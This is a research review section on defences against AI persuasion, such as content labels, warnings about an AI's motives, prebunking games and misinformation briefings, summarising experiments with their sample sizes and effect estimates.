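A much simpler protection is to tell people that an AI wrote what they are reading. The EU's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content, and two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have done the same, according to *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, a policy summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Everyone read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some saw a label crediting an expert AI model, some saw one crediting a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, a news article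 on the *PNAS Nexus* version, that 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

On average, the messages moved people by 9.7 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed persuasion by only 0.1 points, and could have reduced it by about 1.7 points at most. It had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Older people, though, were persuaded about three points less by messages labeled as AI than by those labeled as human.

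The label's wording may have helped the AI persuade people, because an "expert AI model" sounds more impressive than a plain notice that a machine wrote the text. Gallegos and colleagues also corrected the messages' factual errors and chose subjects on which few people hold firm views. On the other hand, 31% of the people who saw no label already assumed that an AI had written the message, so a label would have given them no new information.

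Other studies have found that AI labels somewhat lower people's opinion of a message. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labels lowered ratings of accuracy but had limited effects beyond that. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI. That experiment measured people's opinion of the argument, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured their opinion of the policy. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) draws a similar distinction from earlier research, in which disclosure changed people's ratings of AI content more readily than what they selected or shared.

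A label also gives people little to act on, since it doesn't show where an argument is weak. Labels may still be worth having for other reasons, such as exposing a campaign that uses thousands of fake accounts.

### Warnings about an AI's motives

Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning that describes what the AI is trying to do. Their September 2026 paper, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, reports two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans and has not yet been peer reviewed. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 talked with people about housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political subjects. The AI argued against each participant's view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle.

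Some participants first read a few sentences warning that language models make unintentional mistakes, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and "may present information in a biased or selective way". The warning reduced the change in their opinions by 48% (plausible range about 37% to 60%). The average reduction in points was about two on a 100-point scale.

The percentage is less certain than the difference in points, because people with strong opinions tend to give a more moderate answer the second time anyway. Some of the change among people who got no warning would therefore have happened without the AI, so the warning may have removed more than half of the AI's real influence. But the warning's effect may also be smaller than measured, because people who have just read that an AI might manipulate them may not want to admit that it changed their minds.

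Trust in AI in general fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people against political persuasion without making them distrust AI altogether. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the warning helped people tell accurate arguments from misleading ones, because the AI always had instructions to persuade and the researchers didn't compare the two kinds.

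Ordinary GPT-4o moved belief in conspiracy theories by 12 or 13 points, depending on which side it argued. If the warning had halved any AI's influence regardless of what it argued, it would have prevented about six points of the harmful increase in belief and about six points of the beneficial decrease.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, show that an LLM is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased, even when it has been told to be truthful. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. They instructed the AI to argue for the economists' view.

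Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the political party they opposed. Another group read a stronger version with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside a leading politician from that party. A third group read that AI models can be biased, though not in any particular direction, and that their makers try to correct this. The control group saw a blank screen.

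In the control group, agreement with the rejected belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the lighter party message and by 0.86 after the stronger one, 28% less than in the control group. The share who completely reversed their view was 34% in the control group and 22% after the stronger message, so if the economists are right, the warning left more people with the wrong view.

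The people who saw the stronger message wrote more than the control group and argued more with the chatbot. This resembled critical evaluation, although the photograph had given them no reason to doubt the argument about trade deficits. A message that works through dislike of the other party is itself closer to manipulation than to rational persuasion, and a politician who wanted supporters to ignore an accurate chatbot could use it as easily as a watchdog group could.

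### Training people before they need it

Fan and colleagues tested a chatbot that asks people for money as part of an experiment on LLMimic, a training game. The player acts as a language model going through the stages of its training. She predicts the next word of a sentence, then imitates sample answers, and finally picks which of two replies a rater would prefer. Some examples show how a model learns to use emotional appeals or tailor a message to its reader.

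In December 2025, 274 Americans either played the game, which takes about 15 minutes, or watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked with one of three GPT-4o chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one asked for money without giving a specific cause, and one recommended hotels and gave priority to certain "featured" ones. Players had 42% lower odds of following the chatbot's request or recommendation than those who watched the video. If half of the video group followed it, about 37% of the players would. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero.

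The game reduced compliance in all three cases, including the charity appeal, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to build general resistance. They also see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, players offered more to the charity than non-players did ($72 against $63 on average) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43 against $61). These averages are weak evidence because they come from small, self-selected groups and no real money changed hands.

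It isn't clear why the game worked. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount after the game and after the video. Players rated their own knowledge of AI more highly after the game, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade, so asking people whether they feel more knowledgeable would be a poor way to choose between training courses.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured discernment directly in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, most of them false or misleading, to find which persuasion strategies recur and which tend to appear together. Appeals to authority and emotion were the most common, and conspiracy theories often came with fear and fabricated information. The researchers turned this "playbook" of strategies into a briefing with practice questions and a reminder that a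 persuasive technique doesn't prove a claim false.

In a preregistered experiment, 749 Americans read one of five briefings or controls and then rated how believable 20 claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. Seven claims were true, and the other 13 were false claims written by GPT-4o. Discernment here means the gap between a person's average ratings of the true and false claims.

| Comparison of the full briefing with no briefing | Change in the gap, in points | Plausible range |
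|---|---|---|
| All claims | +0.23 | Could be chance |
| Claims on unfamiliar subjects | +0.42 | +0.03 to +0.80 |
| Claims on familiar subjects | +0.04 | −0.43 to +0.50 |

The average gain could be due to chance, so the main result was negative. The benefit on unfamiliar subjects comes from a secondary test, though the researchers had planned it in advance. That benefit makes sense, because someone who knows the facts doesn't need to judge a claim by its style.

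The briefing didn't make people cynical. Belief in true claims was about 5.1 out of 7 with or without it, while belief in false claims fell by about 0.2 points. Of the people who had to read about the strategies, 85% finished the experiment, compared with 92% of those who didn't, so the remaining participants may have been more motivated than average.

The reminder about persuasive techniques may be important. When Guo and colleagues gave the strategies to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without the reminder, it rated true claims as less believable and its discernment got worse. With the reminder, its discernment improved. The researchers didn't detect the same problem in people, but it could arise because true public health messages also cite authorities and appeal to fear.

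Earlier research on this kind of training, often called inoculation or prebunking, has produced mixed results. Guo and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which games about misinformation made people more sceptical without improving their discernment, and a trial in which training against emotional manipulation worked only alongside a reminder to think about accuracy. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a more favourable analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which training improved discernment without causing general distrust. Most of this work used headlines and social media posts, which, unlike chatbots, don't respond to the reader.

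### Whether the skill lasts

A chatbot could also teach people to judge claims by discussing examples with them. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested this over four weeks with 67 people from the United States and Britain. In three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which could search the web and argued for the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

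The conversations raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people had the AI's help. Part of this gain reflects the choice of material, because the researchers had started with 55 news items and removed six that the AI got wrong. A chatbot that made mistakes would have helped less and misled some people.

The improvement didn't carry over to new items. In the last session, people's unaided accuracy right after using the AI was 15.3 points lower than at the same stage of the first session. They recognised real news about as well as before but missed more of the fakes.

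Rani and colleagues suggest that the AI may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation. The experiment can't establish this because it had no group that did the same task without AI, so it can't rule out that people got tired or bored with judging headlines. The start of each session is a better test of lasting skill, since by then nobody had used the study's AI for two weeks. Accuracy at the start of the session was 6.8 points lower in week four than in week zero, a difference that could be due to chance. The study therefore gives no sign that people learned anything lasting, and only weak evidence that they lost skill.

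The AI's style may matter. At the start of sessions, people did better at spotting fakes if the AI had asked them guiding questions and worse if it had given away the answer immediately. These correlations come from an exploratory analysis of many strategies, so they still need to be tested in an experiment. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback taught participants to doubt an unreliable adviser, but they only had to learn about one adviser, which is easier than learning to judge news in general.

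None of the other experiments in this section followed people long enough to show whether the protection lasts. A warning that halves persuasion for ten minutes may have no effect a week later, when the user has forgotten it.

### Why warnings failed with autocomplete

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned people about a biased writing assistant and found no reduction in its influence, while Orchinik and Rand's warning halved the influence of a chatbot. The experiments differ in several ways, any of which could explain the different results. The percentages in the table are only roughly comparable, because some refer to opinions and others to choices.

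| Experiment | What people learned | Task | Change in the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can have instructions to persuade and may select facts | Political conversation | 48% lower |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, stronger message | The AI favours the other party | Conversation about economics | 28% lower |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues, dismissible alerts | This reply may be manipulative | Planning with a chatbot | 25% lower |
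| Costello and colleagues | The AI will try to change your mind | Conversation about a conspiracy theory | 17% lower, could be chance |
| *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* | The chatbot promotes some books, with labels on each | Choosing a book | 9% lower, could be chance |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The assistant is biased | Writing an essay | No detectable reduction |

People may resist persuasion better when it is open, but openness can't be the whole explanation. A chatbot that argues against your opinion is obviously trying to change it, while an autocomplete tool seems only to save typing. But alerts helped in the watchdog experiment even though the manipulation there was hidden too. In the book experiment, the warning and labels disclosed the promotion, yet more than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book.

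The difference between specific and general warnings doesn't explain much either. Orchinik and Rand told some people exactly which side the AI would argue for. This reduced the change in opinion by 3.5 points, about the same as the 3.2 points for the general warning, though both estimates have wide margins of error, so a moderate difference could exist. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that naming a direction mattered, but their general message also reassured people that companies try to correct bias. The autocomplete warnings were at least specific enough to say that the assistant was biased.

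Timing alone doesn't explain why some warnings work and others don't. Orchinik and Rand's warning came before the AI's influence and worked, but the autocomplete warnings failed even when they came before the writing task. Nobody has tried putting an alert beside each biased autocomplete suggestion, though alerts of that kind helped most in the watchdog experiment.

The difference between reading and writing fits the results better. Someone who reads an argument can answer it, as the people who got DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger message did. Someone who accepts half a sentence from an assistant is making the argument herself, so she has no opponent to answer, and writing it may shift her opinion even if she distrusts the tool. However, no experiment has given the same warning to people who read the AI's arguments and people who write with its help, and the book experiment shows that a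 warning can do little even when people only read and choose.

Participants in the political conversations also had an earlier answer to stick to, because they had just rated their opinion, whereas the book buyers hadn't chosen anything before the chatbot made its recommendations. This difference would explain both results, but researchers haven't tested it by having only some people write down their view before a warning.

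The wording of the warnings may matter as well. Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned selective information, which gave it an advantage if the autocomplete warnings led people to look for false statements. Nobody has tried that wording with autocomplete.

Chance could also explain some of the contrast. In the book experiment, the true effect of the warning and labels could be anywhere from a drop of about 12 percentage points in sponsored choices to a rise of one point. A warning that removed a fifth of the chatbot's influence could therefore have appeared ineffective.

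A single experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers could present the same one-sided arguments either in a chat or as autocomplete suggestions, warn participants either that the AI makes mistakes or that it selects which arguments to show, and ask only half of them to record their opinion beforehand. If the AI also argued for the true side with half of the participants and the false side with the rest, the results would show whether a warning helps people tell true claims from false ones or only makes them harder to persuade.
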